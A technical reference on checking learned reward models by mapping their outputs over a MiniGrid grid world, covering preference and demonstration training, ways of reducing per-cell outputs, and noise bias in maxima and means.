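# Mapping a learned reward model over a grid environment to check its preferences

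## What is a learned reward model, and why draw it on a grid?

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in a description of what an agent is doing and outputs a number that is high for behaviour people want and low for behaviour they do not. Engineers train one on human feedback when they cannot write the scoring rule by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A person recognises a clean table at once, but it is unclear how to write "clean" as a formula over the robot's sensor readings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to collect as much of the model's reward as it can, so errors in the model carry over into what the agent pursues.

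A reward map is a way to look for such mistakes. In a small grid world, a person can query the reward model at every position the agent could occupy, colour each cell by the output, and compare the heat map with the preferences behind the feedback. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, drew these maps for 10 by 10 grids to find out whether simplifying a reward function makes it easier to read. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, drew them to compare what a model learns from different types of feedback.

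### MiniGrid and the running example

MiniGrid is a Python library of small two-dimensional worlds for reinforcement learning research. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. Each world is a grid of square tiles that are either empty or hold an object such as a wall, a key or a goal. The agent stands on one tile and faces one of four directions, numbered 0 to 3 in the documentation of EnvPool, a library with its own version of the MiniGrid tasks. Only three of the seven actions, turn left, turn right and move forward, are useful in a task that consists of walking, and *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues, 2019) uses just these three. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, and by default the same action in the same state always has the same result.

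The agent's direction affects how many steps it needs to reach the goal. An agent on the tile next to the goal is one step away if it faces the goal and three steps away if it faces away, because it has to turn twice before it can move.

The example that runs through the whole of this reference is an 8 by 8 grid with walls around the edge:

```
# # # # # # # #
# A . . L . . #
# . . . L . . #
# . . . . . . #
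# . . . L . . #
# . . . L . . #
# . . . L . G #
# # # # # # # #
```

The agent starts at A, facing right. G is the goal, L is lava, and stepping onto either ends the episode. The grid has 36 cells inside its walls. With four orientations per cell and three actions per state, that makes 144 states and 432 state-action pairs. The fastest route to the goal goes through the gap in the lava and takes 13 steps (ten forward moves and three turns). The layout enlarges a standard task, the Farama Foundation's *Lava Gap*, which comes only in sizes 5, 6 and 7. The people who give feedback in this example want the agent to reach the goal quickly and avoid the lava, and these are the intended preferences. Any reward values attached to this grid, here or later, are invented for illustration.

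MiniGrid also has its own reward, but it is a poor standard for checking a learned reward model. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, an agent that reaches the goal receives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and every other outcome gives zero. With 100 steps allowed, the 13-step route gets 0.883. An agent that walks straight ahead from the start and burns in the lava on its third step gets zero, as does one that wanders harmlessly until time runs out, so the formula doesn't capture a preference for wandering over the lava. The formula also depends on the step count, which can't be determined from position and orientation, so no colouring of the 144 states could reproduce it exactly.

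### Reward is immediate, value looks ahead

A state is everything about the world that bears on what happens next. In the example that means position and orientation, since the walls, the lava and the goal never move. A transition is one step of behaviour: a state, an action and the next state. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives each action a probability in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

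$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and, in the usual formulation, below 1. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with γ = 0 considers only the next reward, and that it gives later rewards more weight as γ approaches 1.

Discounting can reverse a preference without changing any reward, so a map of the rewards would look the same before and after the reversal. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) use a grid in which each step gives a reward of −0.04 and the possible endings give +1 and −1. In the running example, this scheme would give +1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. Without discounting, an agent facing the lava would collect −4 by turning in circles for 100 steps, so stepping into the lava, at −1, is the better choice. With γ = 0.9, the same 100 steps total about −0.4, which makes circling better.

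The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards, under a given policy or under the best possible one. Suppose a simpler reward pays 1 for the step onto the goal and 0 for everything else, again with γ = 0.9. The optimal value is 1 when the agent is next to the goal and facing it, 0.9 one step further back, and about 0.28 at the start, 13 steps from the goal. A heat map of these values slopes down smoothly from the goal across the whole grid, while a heat map of the rewards is blank except for the final step. People who expect a good reward map to look like a hill with the goal on top are usually picturing the value function.

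### Training on comparisons

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. A rater could also mark the two as equally good, or as impossible to compare, in which case the pair stayed out of the data. Nobody gave a score to any single state. The training procedure has to work backwards from choices between clips to rewards for individual steps, and it does so with a statistical assumption that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If σ¹ and σ² are the two clips and r̂ is the reward model, the probability that a person prefers the first is

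$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Each sum adds up the model's rewards over one clip, and the probability that the rater prefers the first clip depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is 50% when the sums are equal, 73% when the first clip's sum is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Christiano and colleagues also included a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs.

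Because only differences count, adding the same constant to every reward does not affect comparisons between clips of equal length. Zero therefore has no special meaning, and a positive output on a lava cell does not by itself show that the model favours lava.

Because the formula adds up the rewards in each clip, it does not identify which step earned the preference. Suppose a rater prefers a three-step clip that ends on the goal to one that ends in the lava. If the model stores one number per state-action pair, and no step occurs twice, fitting this choice raises all three rewards in the winning clip by the same amount, including the two for crossing ordinary floor. Only further comparisons in which those floor steps appear in losing clips can bring the two rewards back down. This may partly explain a pattern that Baur and colleagues found when they fitted 256 comparisons on a 10 by 10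 grid. The comparisons covered much of the grid but could put high reward on intermediate cells that the agent often passed through.

### Training on demonstrations

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The basic method looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's policy earns at least as high an expected return as any other policy. Real demonstrators are not perfect, so a common softer version, which Baur and colleagues use, assumes that the probability of picking an action grows exponentially with its optimal action value. This value is the return from taking the action and then behaving optimally.

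Value enters the calculation directly here, because a demonstrator who turns right at the gap shows that turning right leads somewhere good, and the algorithm has to infer which later rewards would make that so. Many reward functions fit the demonstration. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrated one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward function is not identifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. In practice the information is far from perfect. In the running example, one demonstration of the fastest route contains 13 of the 432 state-action pairs, and none of them touches lava.

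### How a model can fit its data and miss the point

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model on images of a small grid world where the goal block appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent reached the goal and covered it, and 0 otherwise. The model learned directly from these true reward values, which is easier than learning from human feedback, and its outputs matched them closely in the training world.

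The model had instead learned to output a value close to 1 whenever no goal block was visible, as happens when the agent covers the goal. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this with hand-made inputs. The output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal from the world, although the agent had reached nothing, and close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent stood on one of them. Agents trained on this reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a new world with two goals. The researchers point out that the rule would fail badly in a world with an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it, because the agent would be rewarded for going to that object.

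In that experiment, two rules agreed on all the training data. Missing data can cause similar errors. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on synthetic comparisons, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, giving the original agent more practice between rounds of data collection improved that agent but made the later ones worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the well-practised agent produced almost only clips of good running, so the reward model had few examples of how a beginner improves. They did not find a significant effect of this kind in their small grid-like worlds, but the reward models there could still be wrong in places the data rarely covered.

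Raters may not answer the question that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. Most short clips from the running example contain neither the goal nor the lava, and a person asked to choose between two of them will probably prefer the one in which the agent gets closer to the goal. That is a sensible judgement about the agent's prospects, or value, but the formula treats it as a comparison of summed immediate rewards. Jenner and Gleave similarly observe that human feedback may already reward incremental progress. As a result, the learned reward slopes upward toward the goal. This slope may be harmless, since one kind of progress bonus, potential shaping, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it may be a different kind of bonus.

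*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes a tacit assumption behind learned reward models, that the learned function, which is only a surrogate for the true reward, leads to the same optimal policy. Predicting raters' choices correctly does not establish this, because an agent trained on the model may go to places that no rater saw.

### Why a grid, and what the map has to support

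The usual way to check a reward model is to train an agent on it and watch how it behaves. Jenner and Gleave argue for also examining the model directly, because training an agent can take a lot of compute, and if the agent behaves badly, it is unclear whether the reward model or the training is at fault. Michaud and colleagues add that an objective is often simpler than the behaviour that achieves it, so errors may be easier to find in the reward than in the policy.

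For most environments, though, looking at the model directly means looking at a sample of its outputs. When Jenner and Gleave moved from grids to mountain car, a standard control task in which a car has to get up a hill, there were infinitely many possible transitions, and they could only plot the reward along particular trajectories. A grid removes that limit. In the running example 432 queries cover every combination of position, orientation and action, and because each action has one fixed result, they also cover every transition. No bad output can hide in a part of the space that nobody sampled. (The 72 queries that start on the goal or on lava are odd ones, since the episode is over by then and the agent never acts from there.)

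The list of queries is complete for only one context. The context includes the goal's location, whether a door is open, and everything else in the state except the agent's position and orientation. Each new context needs its own set of queries.

The inference being tested is that if the map looks right, the model learned what we meant. This holds only if the map represents the model's outputs faithfully, those outputs express the intended preferences in this layout, and they do so because the model learned the right rule, so that the match survives a change of layout. The model that Michaud and colleagues trained would have met the first two conditions but not the third. A map of its outputs over all positions in either training layout would have shown one bright cell at the goal and almost nothing anywhere else, which is what the true reward looks like.

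## How is a reward model reduced to one number per cell?

In the running example, a reward model that scores state-action pairs has twelve outputs for each cell (four orientations times three actions), but a reward map can show only one colour per cell. The projection is the rule that turns the twelve numbers into one. Depending on the rule, a map of the same model can show the danger of the lava clearly or not at all.

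### The procedure

The code below fixes the context, puts the agent in every position in turn, queries the model and reduces the outputs.

```
for each cell c that the agent can stand on:
    for each orientation d in 0, 1, 2, 3:
        env = copy of the world in the fixed context
        put the agent at c, facing d
        x = observe(env)                  # same function as in training
        for each action a in left, right, forward:
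            env2 = copy of env, after action a
            x2 = observe(env2)
            out[c, d, a] = model(x, a, x2)  # omit a or x2 if not an input
    M[c] = projection(out[c])
draw M as a heat map
```

The `observe` line needs the most care, because a MiniGrid agent can receive the same world in different forms. *StructRL* (2026) uses the full grid, including the agent, as three layers of numbers for object type, colour and state. In *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021), the entry at the agent's position holds a type, a zero and the agent's direction. Someone who moves the agent by editing these numbers has to change both its old cell and its new one. If the old entry remains, the input shows two agents, which never happened in training, and the output could be anything. Using the training code's observation function avoids this.

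By default, a MiniGrid agent sees only a square of 7 by 7 tiles in the direction it faces, including its own tile, and cannot see through walls or closed doors (*RIDE*, 2020). Different cells can therefore look identical. In a 16 by 16 room (walls included) that is empty except for a goal in the bottom right corner, an agent facing right gets the same view from 63 cells. A model with only this view as input has to give all 63 the same reward, so the map will have a large flat block whatever the model learned.

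Some inputs have no place on the grid. For example, the state in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) includes the number of steps since the episode began. If a reward model takes the step count as input, that count is part of the context, and the map for step 5 may differ from the map for step 90. Some models also return more than one number per query. The model Baur and colleagues trained returns a mean and a variance for each state-action pair, and they display both.

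### Rewards on states, actions and transitions

How much the projection has to reduce depends on what the model takes as input.

| Model input | Queries in the running example | Outputs per cell | What to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 144 | 4 | Orientations |
| State and action | 432 | 12 | Actions, then orientations |
| Transition | 432 | 12 | Next states (if chance plays a part), then actions, then orientations |

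The simplest case is a reward that depends only on the state. Each cell then has one output per orientation, and the map can show the output for one orientation or the maximum or average of all four.

With a reward on states and actions, the three outputs for each orientation also have to be combined into one, and it is no longer obvious which cell an output belongs to. In econirl's *Gridworld navigation* (2026), an example from a software library for inferring rewards from behaviour, the move that reaches the goal earns a bonus of 10. If a map puts each output in the cell where the agent acts, the two cells next to the corner goal will have high values. The gridworld in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives its reward when the agent enters a cell, so it is natural to put the output in the cell where the agent arrives. Both conventions are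 reasonable, but they place the high values one cell apart, so a map should be labelled with the convention it uses.

A reward on transitions adds the next state. If an action can have several results, the natural reduction is a sum over next states, weighted by their probabilities T:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \hat r(s,a,s')$$

Taking this sum is fairly safe. Jenner and Gleave point out that moving reward between the possible next states does not change the optimal policy, as long as the sum and the probabilities stay the same. Reductions over actions have no such guarantee, because a policy consists of choices between actions. In MiniGrid, where an action normally has one fixed result, the sum has a single term.

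### Leaving out impossible transitions

A transition model accepts any pair of states, including pairs that no action connects. Looping over every state, action and next state in the running example would produce 144 × 3 × 144 = 62,208 queries, of which only 432 are possible transitions. The rest include walking through a wall, jumping across the room, and turning left but ending up facing right. They also include moving one cell up in a single step while facing right, which would be an ordinary move in a gridworld without orientations.

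The agent can walk into a wall, though, and 24 of the 432 transitions are bumps of this kind. They should be queried separately because a bump can earn a different reward from a normal step. In the gridworld of *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, an agent that tries to leave the grid receives the time penalty of its current cell again, but the mildly good or bad objects in that cell have no further effect. A script that finds the next cell by adding one to a coordinate would put the agent inside the wall. The code above avoids this mistake by using the environment to carry out the action.

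Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards are unreliable on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, because training never includes them. They also built a reward function by hand that returned a sensible reward for every possible transition and random noise for every impossible one. In a simulated task of steering between bouncing balls, agents trained on this function earned an average of 12.2 per episode by the true reward, against 12.0 for agents trained on the same function without the noise. A map that included the impossible transitions would make the function look badly broken, even though the noise had little effect on the agents' average reward.

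The exception is a model that people plan to reuse in a changed world. If a wall becomes a doorway, transitions through it become possible and the model's output for them matters. The right check is to replace the wall with a doorway in the context and run the procedure again, so that the rest of the input is consistent with the move.

### Best action, uniform average or average under a policy

Three reductions over actions are common. For a state s, a set of actions A and a policy π, they are

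$$M_{\text{best}}(s) = \max_a \hat r(s,a)$$

$$M_{\text{uniform}}(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a \hat r(s,a)$$

$$M_{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \hat r(s,a)$$

Suppose the model outputs 0 for turning left, 0.2 for turning right and −1 for moving forward when the agent stands directly in front of the lava. On open floor, the outputs are 0, 0 and 0.2. Suppose also a trained agent picks the action with the highest output 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time.

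| Reduction | Facing the lava | Open floor |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Uniform average | −0.27 | 0.07 |
| Average under the policy | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The best-action value is the most reward the agent could collect on its next step. It is the same in both states, so the map doesn't show the penalty for stepping into the lava. It also doesn't predict what a good agent will collect, because a good agent sometimes accepts less now to get more later. Taking the maximum also biases the value upwards when the outputs are noisy. If the three outputs have the same true value and differ only by independent, normally distributed errors, the largest is on average about 0.85 standard deviations too high. Cells where the model is noisier therefore look better.

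Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, mapped untrained reward networks on 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 grids by taking the maximum over actions in each cell. The networks already had peaks, in different places for different random seeds, and agents did much better when a peak happened to line up with the goal. So a peak near the goal is good evidence of learning only if a map drawn before training lacks it.

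The uniform average is the expected next-step reward for an agent that acts at random. It shows the lava clearly, but its values depend on which actions are included. MiniGrid has seven actions, and the example leaves out four. If the model's output for each of those four were 0, including them would change the average in front of the lava from −0.27 to −0.11. Those outputs would also be unreliable if the training data contained none of the four actions.

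The average under a policy is the reward one particular agent collects on average from that state. It helps explain that agent's behaviour, but it is a weak check on the reward model, because the better the agent is at avoiding the lava, the fainter the lava appears on the map. An error in the reward for an action this agent never takes does not appear at all, though a different agent trained on the same model might find it.

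To check preferences, it makes sense to draw the lowest output next to the highest. In the example, the lowest output is −1 in front of the lava and 0 on open floor, so the penalty is easy to find.

### Querying everywhere or averaging over visits

The procedure so far queries the model at every position, whether or not any agent has been there. A second approach takes recorded behaviour, computes the model's reward for each recorded step, and averages the results in each cell. With uniform averages over orientations and actions, the two formulas are

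$$M_{\text{all}}(c) = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{d}\sum_{a} \hat r(c,d,a)$$

$$M_{\text{visited}}(c) = \frac{1}{N(c)}\sum_{t\,:\,\text{agent in } c} \hat r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{d}\sum_{a} \frac{N(c,d,a)}{N(c)}\, \hat r(c,d,a)$$

Here N(c) is the number of recorded steps that start in cell c, and N(c,d,a) is the number of those in which the agent faced direction d and took action a. Both formulas average the same twelve outputs with different weights, as the last expression shows. Averaging over visits is a version of averaging under a policy, using whatever policy produced the recordings, but it also weights each direction by how often the agent faced it.

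*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) presents maps of this second kind for simulated agents in a branching maze with 127 positions and one rewarded end point. Each map shows the predicted reward on arrival at each position, averaged over the last 50 runs. Agents that mostly explored, with or without some reward-seeking, reliably learned where the reward was, while agents that pursued reward most of the time often ended up with weak or inaccurate maps. The agent's habits determined both what the model trained on and which predictions went into the average, so the maps can't separate these two effects. Querying every position of the finished models would have isolated the effect of training.

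The formula is undefined for unvisited cells, where N(c) is zero. A recording of the fastest route through the running example would colour only 10 of the 36 cells. It is better to leave the rest blank than to fill them with zeros, because zero may already have a meaning. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, give each state-action pair the average return of the past trajectories that contain it, after scaling returns to run from 0 to 1. Pairs that no trajectory contains get 0, which is also the score of a pair that occurred only in the worst trajectory so far. This may be harmless for training their agents, but on a map it would make an unexplored corner look the same as a terrible one.

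Querying everywhere, by contrast, colours cells that the training data never covered as if their values were reliable. It is still the better default for checking a reward model, because a new agent may go to those cells. A separate panel beside the map can show the visit counts.

### Each map covers one context

In MiniGrid's *DoorKey* task, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach the goal. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the environment gives no reward for the first two steps, but a model trained on human comparisons might reward them, since raters tend to like progress. If so, its output should be highest near the key before the agent picks it up, near the door until the agent opens it, and near the goal after that. Each situation is a different slice of the same function, so each needs its own panel. Averaging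 the three would give a map with three moderately bright spots, which doesn't match the model's output in any of the situations.

The set of cells changes between panels. Objects block forward movement, and the agent picks up the key from a neighbouring cell, so it can't stand where the key lies. That cell should be blank in the panel for before pickup, but it is ordinary floor in the later panels. Before pickup, the code can also place the agent behind the locked door, but the agent could not have got there without the key, so the reward model's outputs for those cells are as unreliable as its outputs for impossible transitions.

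To draw the second panel, the code has to take the key off the floor and give it to the agent. *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter* (2021), which uses MiniGrid's partial view, lists the carried item as part of what the agent observes. In that view, removing the key without giving it to the agent would describe a world where the key has disappeared. The full-grid encoding has no layer for carried items, so the missing key is the only sign that the agent has it.

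The agent can also drop the key in many different places, so there are too many contexts to draw them all. A sensible selection is one context from each stage of a successful episode.

### Displays that keep more of the numbers

Drawing more than one number per cell also avoids some of the reduction. Jenner and Gleave divide each cell into four triangles with a circle in the middle. Each triangle's colour shows the reward for leaving the cell in that direction, and the circle's colour shows the reward for staying. Their gridworld has no orientations, so these five shapes cover every possible transition, and the plots could show the full effect of simplifying a reward function.

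For MiniGrid, each of the four triangles can hold the output for moving forward while facing the way the triangle points. The other eight of the twelve outputs are for turns, which leave the agent in its cell, so the circle has to hold their average or maximum. This reduces the twelve numbers to five instead of one, and keeps the ones that matter most for lava. In a cell to the left of a lava tile, the right-hand triangle would be dark and the rest of the cell normal.

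Arrows discard more information but are easier to read on a large grid. In a 50 by 50 world, Gangwani and colleagues drew an arrow in each cell towards the action with the highest reward, with a length proportional to that reward and no arrow where all actions had zero reward. After 15,000 episodes, a band of sensible arrows ran diagonally from the start to the goal. Their rewards are averages of whole-trajectory returns, so this route-like pattern is unsurprising. With an ordinary reward model, an arrow shows only which action has the highest immediate reward, and following the arrows may not lead anywhere useful. Like the best-action map, arrows also leave out every penalty except where all the actions are bad.

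Plotting the values in separate panels preserves all of them. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) shows hand-designed and computed rewards for a 7 by 7 world as four grids, one each for up, left, down and right. For a second task, in which the agent moves along a line and must collect a key before going to the goal, the thesis uses six bars, one for each of three actions with the key and one for each without it.

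The running example would need twelve panels, one for each combination of orientation and action, to show all 432 outputs. The panel for moving forward while facing right is a good place to start. If the model penalises the lava and rewards the goal directly, that panel should have a dark cell just left of each of the five lava tiles and a bright cell just left of the goal.

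## Should orientations be combined by maximum or by average?

After one of these rules has reduced the three actions to a single number, each cell in the running example still has four outputs, one for each direction the agent can face. Published maps from preference learning are of little use for combining them, because their gridworlds tend to have no orientation. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, the agent's state is its location. Verma and Kambhampati's agent steps up, down, left or right, so the maximum they print in each cell is taken over actions. No preference-learning study appears to state a rule for orientations, so the choice is a plotting convention, and the arguments for or against each option come mostly from arithmetic, not experiments.

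### Four ways to combine four numbers

Let $r_d$ be the output when the agent stands in a given cell facing direction d, and let $n_d$ be the number of recorded steps on which it did so. The four candidates are

$$M_{\max} = \max_d r_d \qquad M_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_d r_d$$

$$M_{\min} = \min_d r_d \qquad M_{\text{visit}} = \frac{\sum_d n_d\, r_d}{\sum_d n_d}$$

The maximum shows whether the cell can be rewarding in at least one orientation, and the minimum shows whether at least one orientation carries a penalty. The mean is the model's expected output for an agent placed in the cell facing a random direction. The visit-weighted mean is the average output over the times that recorded agents were in the cell.

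Some invented outputs show how far apart these can be.

| Cell | Outputs in the four orientations | Maximum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good pose | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Same in every pose | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Next to lava | −1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 |
| One pose never visited | −0.2, 0.1, 0.0, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.35 | −0.2 |

The cell with one good pose ranks above the uniform cell under the maximum and below it under the mean. Which ranking is right depends on what the agent does in the cell. An agent that walks straight through faces only its direction of travel, so it gets 0.9 or 0.1, and neither summary describes that well. An agent that lingers can alternate left and right turns to face the good direction on every second step, averaging 0.5 per step, more than the 0.4 it would get in the uniform cell. If the good direction faces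 a wall, the agent can keep walking into the wall and collect 0.9 on every step. The best argument for the maximum is that a trained agent chooses its pose and will tend to choose the one with the highest reward.

For the same reason, the maximum is a poor way to look for penalties. Suppose a state-scoring model outputs −1 whenever the agent stands on the floor facing lava, and 0 otherwise. In the running example, 12 states in 11 cells get −1. Five of these cells are to the left of a lava tile, five are to the right, and the last is the gap, which accounts for two states because it has lava above and below it. The maximum map is 0 everywhere, so the penalty doesn't appear. The minimum map is −1 in all 11 cells.

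The mean map does show the penalty, but it is also misleading. The ten cells beside the lava have a value of −0.25, and the gap has −0.5 because two of its four orientations face lava. The gap is therefore the darkest cell on the map, even though every safe route to the goal crosses it. An agent walking through the gap from left to right never faces lava there, so it doesn't receive the penalty. Someone who used the mean map to predict behaviour would expect the agent to avoid the gap.

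Suppose recorded agents in the cell with an unvisited pose faced the four directions 10, 6, 4 and 0 times. The visit-weighted mean is then (−2 + 0.6 + 0) ÷ 20 = −0.07, while the maximum is 1.5 and the mean is 0.35. The signs differ only because of the orientation that no recorded agent took. The visit-weighted mean fairly describes what those agents received, but it leaves out the 1.5 that a new agent could collect by turning that way.

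### What noise does to the maximum and the mean

Suppose the output in each orientation is the correct value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The errors partly cancel when the four outputs are averaged, so the average is unbiased and its error has standard deviation σ/2. The maximum over orientations is biased upwards, as is the maximum over actions.

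The size of this effect follows from a short calculation, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which deals with the same problem in reporting the best of several noisy skill estimates, gives the general proof. Take a cell where the correct value is the same in all four orientations, and let F(x) be the probability that one error is below x. The largest of the four is below x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x)⁴. The expected value of the largest error is therefore

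$$E\left[\max_d \varepsilon_d\right] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - F(x)^4\right) dx$$

This is always positive because F(x)⁴ < F(x) whenever 0 < F(x) < 1. For normal errors it is about 1.03σ. Taking the maximum over all twelve outputs of a state-action model, instead of four, raises it to 1.63σ.

Errors with a different distribution could produce a larger bias. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) gives a general upper bound, which is 1.73σ for four equally noisy orientations. According to the paper, the bias is particularly large when the true values are nearly equal. On a reward map, this applies to ordinary floor, where orientation should make no difference. With σ = 0.1, the cell with one good pose would still show about 0.9, because only a very large error could raise another orientation above it. The uniform cell would show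 about 0.5 instead of the correct 0.4.

The maximum therefore brightens cells that the model has learned poorly. Suppose two floor cells have a correct value of 0 in every orientation, but one has σ = 0.1 and the other, in a corner that the training data rarely covered, has σ = 0.5. Their expected maxima are 0.10 and 0.51. A reader would see a faintly warm cell and a bright one, and might conclude that the model had learned a preference for the corner. The expected mean is 0 for both cells. A single mean map can still be wrong about the corner, typically by about 0.25, but it is as likely to be too dark as too bright. The minimum has the opposite bias and would make the corner look dangerous.

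The assumption that the errors are independent is generous to the mean. One network produces all four outputs, often from similar inputs. In the full-grid encoding that *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* describes, turning on the spot changes a single entry. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the part of the error they share moves all four outputs together, and the two results become

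$$\text{bias of the maximum} = 1.03\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho} \qquad \text{error of the mean} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+3\rho}{4}}$$

When the errors at different orientations have a correlation of ρ = 0.75, averaging removes little of the noise, because the error of the mean still has a standard deviation of 0.90σ. The maximum is too high by only 0.51σ on average. The errors are probably less correlated with MiniGrid's default view, because a turn changes most of the input.

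To take the maximum without the upward bias, one can train two models on separate halves of the feedback, pick the best orientation with one, and read its value from the other. At positions where all orientations have the same correct value, the second model's errors are unrelated to the choice, so they average to zero. Elsewhere, the first model will sometimes pick an inferior orientation, and the result will be too low. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) analyzes both this double estimator and the plain maximum, and finds that the double estimator's bias is never positive. However, van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, found that the accuracy of such cross-validation methods depends heavily on the problem. Each model also has only half the data, and their outputs have to be on the same scale.

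### CALVIN: eight orientations, drawn both ways

*Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (Ishida and Henriques, 2021), a paper on robot navigation, includes a comparison of the two displays. It introduces CALVIN, a neural network that learns rewards and the effects of moves from demonstrated shortest paths, then uses them to plan a route. In one experiment, the agent explored 15 by 15 mazes, facing one of eight directions 45 degrees apart. It could move forward or backward, or rotate either way. CALVIN reached the target in 90% of new mazes, and in about 94% when training gave extra weight to steps near the target. Two earlier planners succeeded in fewer than 30% with either training scheme.

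The appendix follows one run, which reached its target after 91 steps, and shows what the network had computed after 30, 60 and 90 steps. The rewards are for the "done" action, which the agent uses to declare that it has arrived, so they don't need to be combined across actions. One row of plots shows all eight orientations arranged radially inside each cell, and the next shows their average as a single colour per cell.

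Ishida and Henriques noticed in the radial plots that the network seemed to have learned to give high reward to one orientation in unexplored cells. They connect this with the small penalty for rotating. The planner spreads value outwards from that orientation, and an agent that arrives facing another way loses little value by turning, so one high-reward orientation is enough to make the whole cell attractive.

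They nonetheless describe the averaged plots as more intuitive, and these plots are easier to read. But the average is a poor match for the mechanism they describe. If one orientation has an output of 1 and the other seven have 0, the average is 0.125, although the planner treats the cell as well worth visiting. The maximum is 1, which is closer to how this planner uses its rewards. Only the radial plot shows that the high output comes from a single orientation.

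The Value Iteration Network, one of the earlier planners, has a single reward map that all eight orientations share, so the maximum, mean and minimum are identical. In the run that Ishida and Henriques show in the appendix, its agent got stuck after 57 steps, turning back and forth between two orientations. No method of combining orientations into one colour per cell could show this, because the agent stays in the same cell as it turns.

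### Reward-prediction plots in MiniGrid

The closest MiniGrid example is *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*. The researchers trained a network to predict reward from the agent's view and a view of the goal, using 10,000 steps of random behaviour in a two-room world. The goal was in one of two places during training and in a third during testing. One version of the network predicted the raw reward, which comes only at the goal. For the other, they smoothed the training data by giving a discounted share of the reward to as many as 64 steps leading up to the goal.

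The paper plots the "average predicted reward" for moving onto each tile. Direction is part of the state in this world, but the paper doesn't define the average, so readers have to guess how it treats orientation. The difference matters most in corners. If the average covers only forward moves onto the tile, a corner tile has just two orientations, both facing a wall, because an agent cannot step into a corner facing any other way. If the average covers all four orientations, half of it comes from orientations that face back into the room.

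The raw version's heat map had narrow peaks at the training goals and a wider bright area around the test goal. In the smoothed version, the peaks disappeared, but a bright patch appeared in the corner of the other room. The researchers then used the networks to guide new agents in a larger, four-room world, giving them a bonus for moving from lower to higher predictions. Agents did significantly better with the raw version. The researchers hypothesize that the smoothed version distracted agents by pushing them into corners, as its heat map would suggest.

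That may well be right, but the map alone can't establish it. If the bright patch comes from one orientation, the bonus rewards facing that way, and an agent might collect it by turning and still leave promptly. If all orientations are bright, the bonus rewards being in the corner, whichever way the agent faces. Separate panels for each direction would distinguish the two cases, and a count of how often agents entered the corners would show whether the problem occurred.

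In a small room with lava, the smoothed version produced a particularly smooth gradient towards the goal. The researchers took this as a sign that the predictions could transfer between similar environments. *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (Hlynsson, 2021) repeats the plots and adds that the network had never seen lava, so the gradient can't reflect anything the network had learned about danger. Some of the smoothness might come from the averaging.

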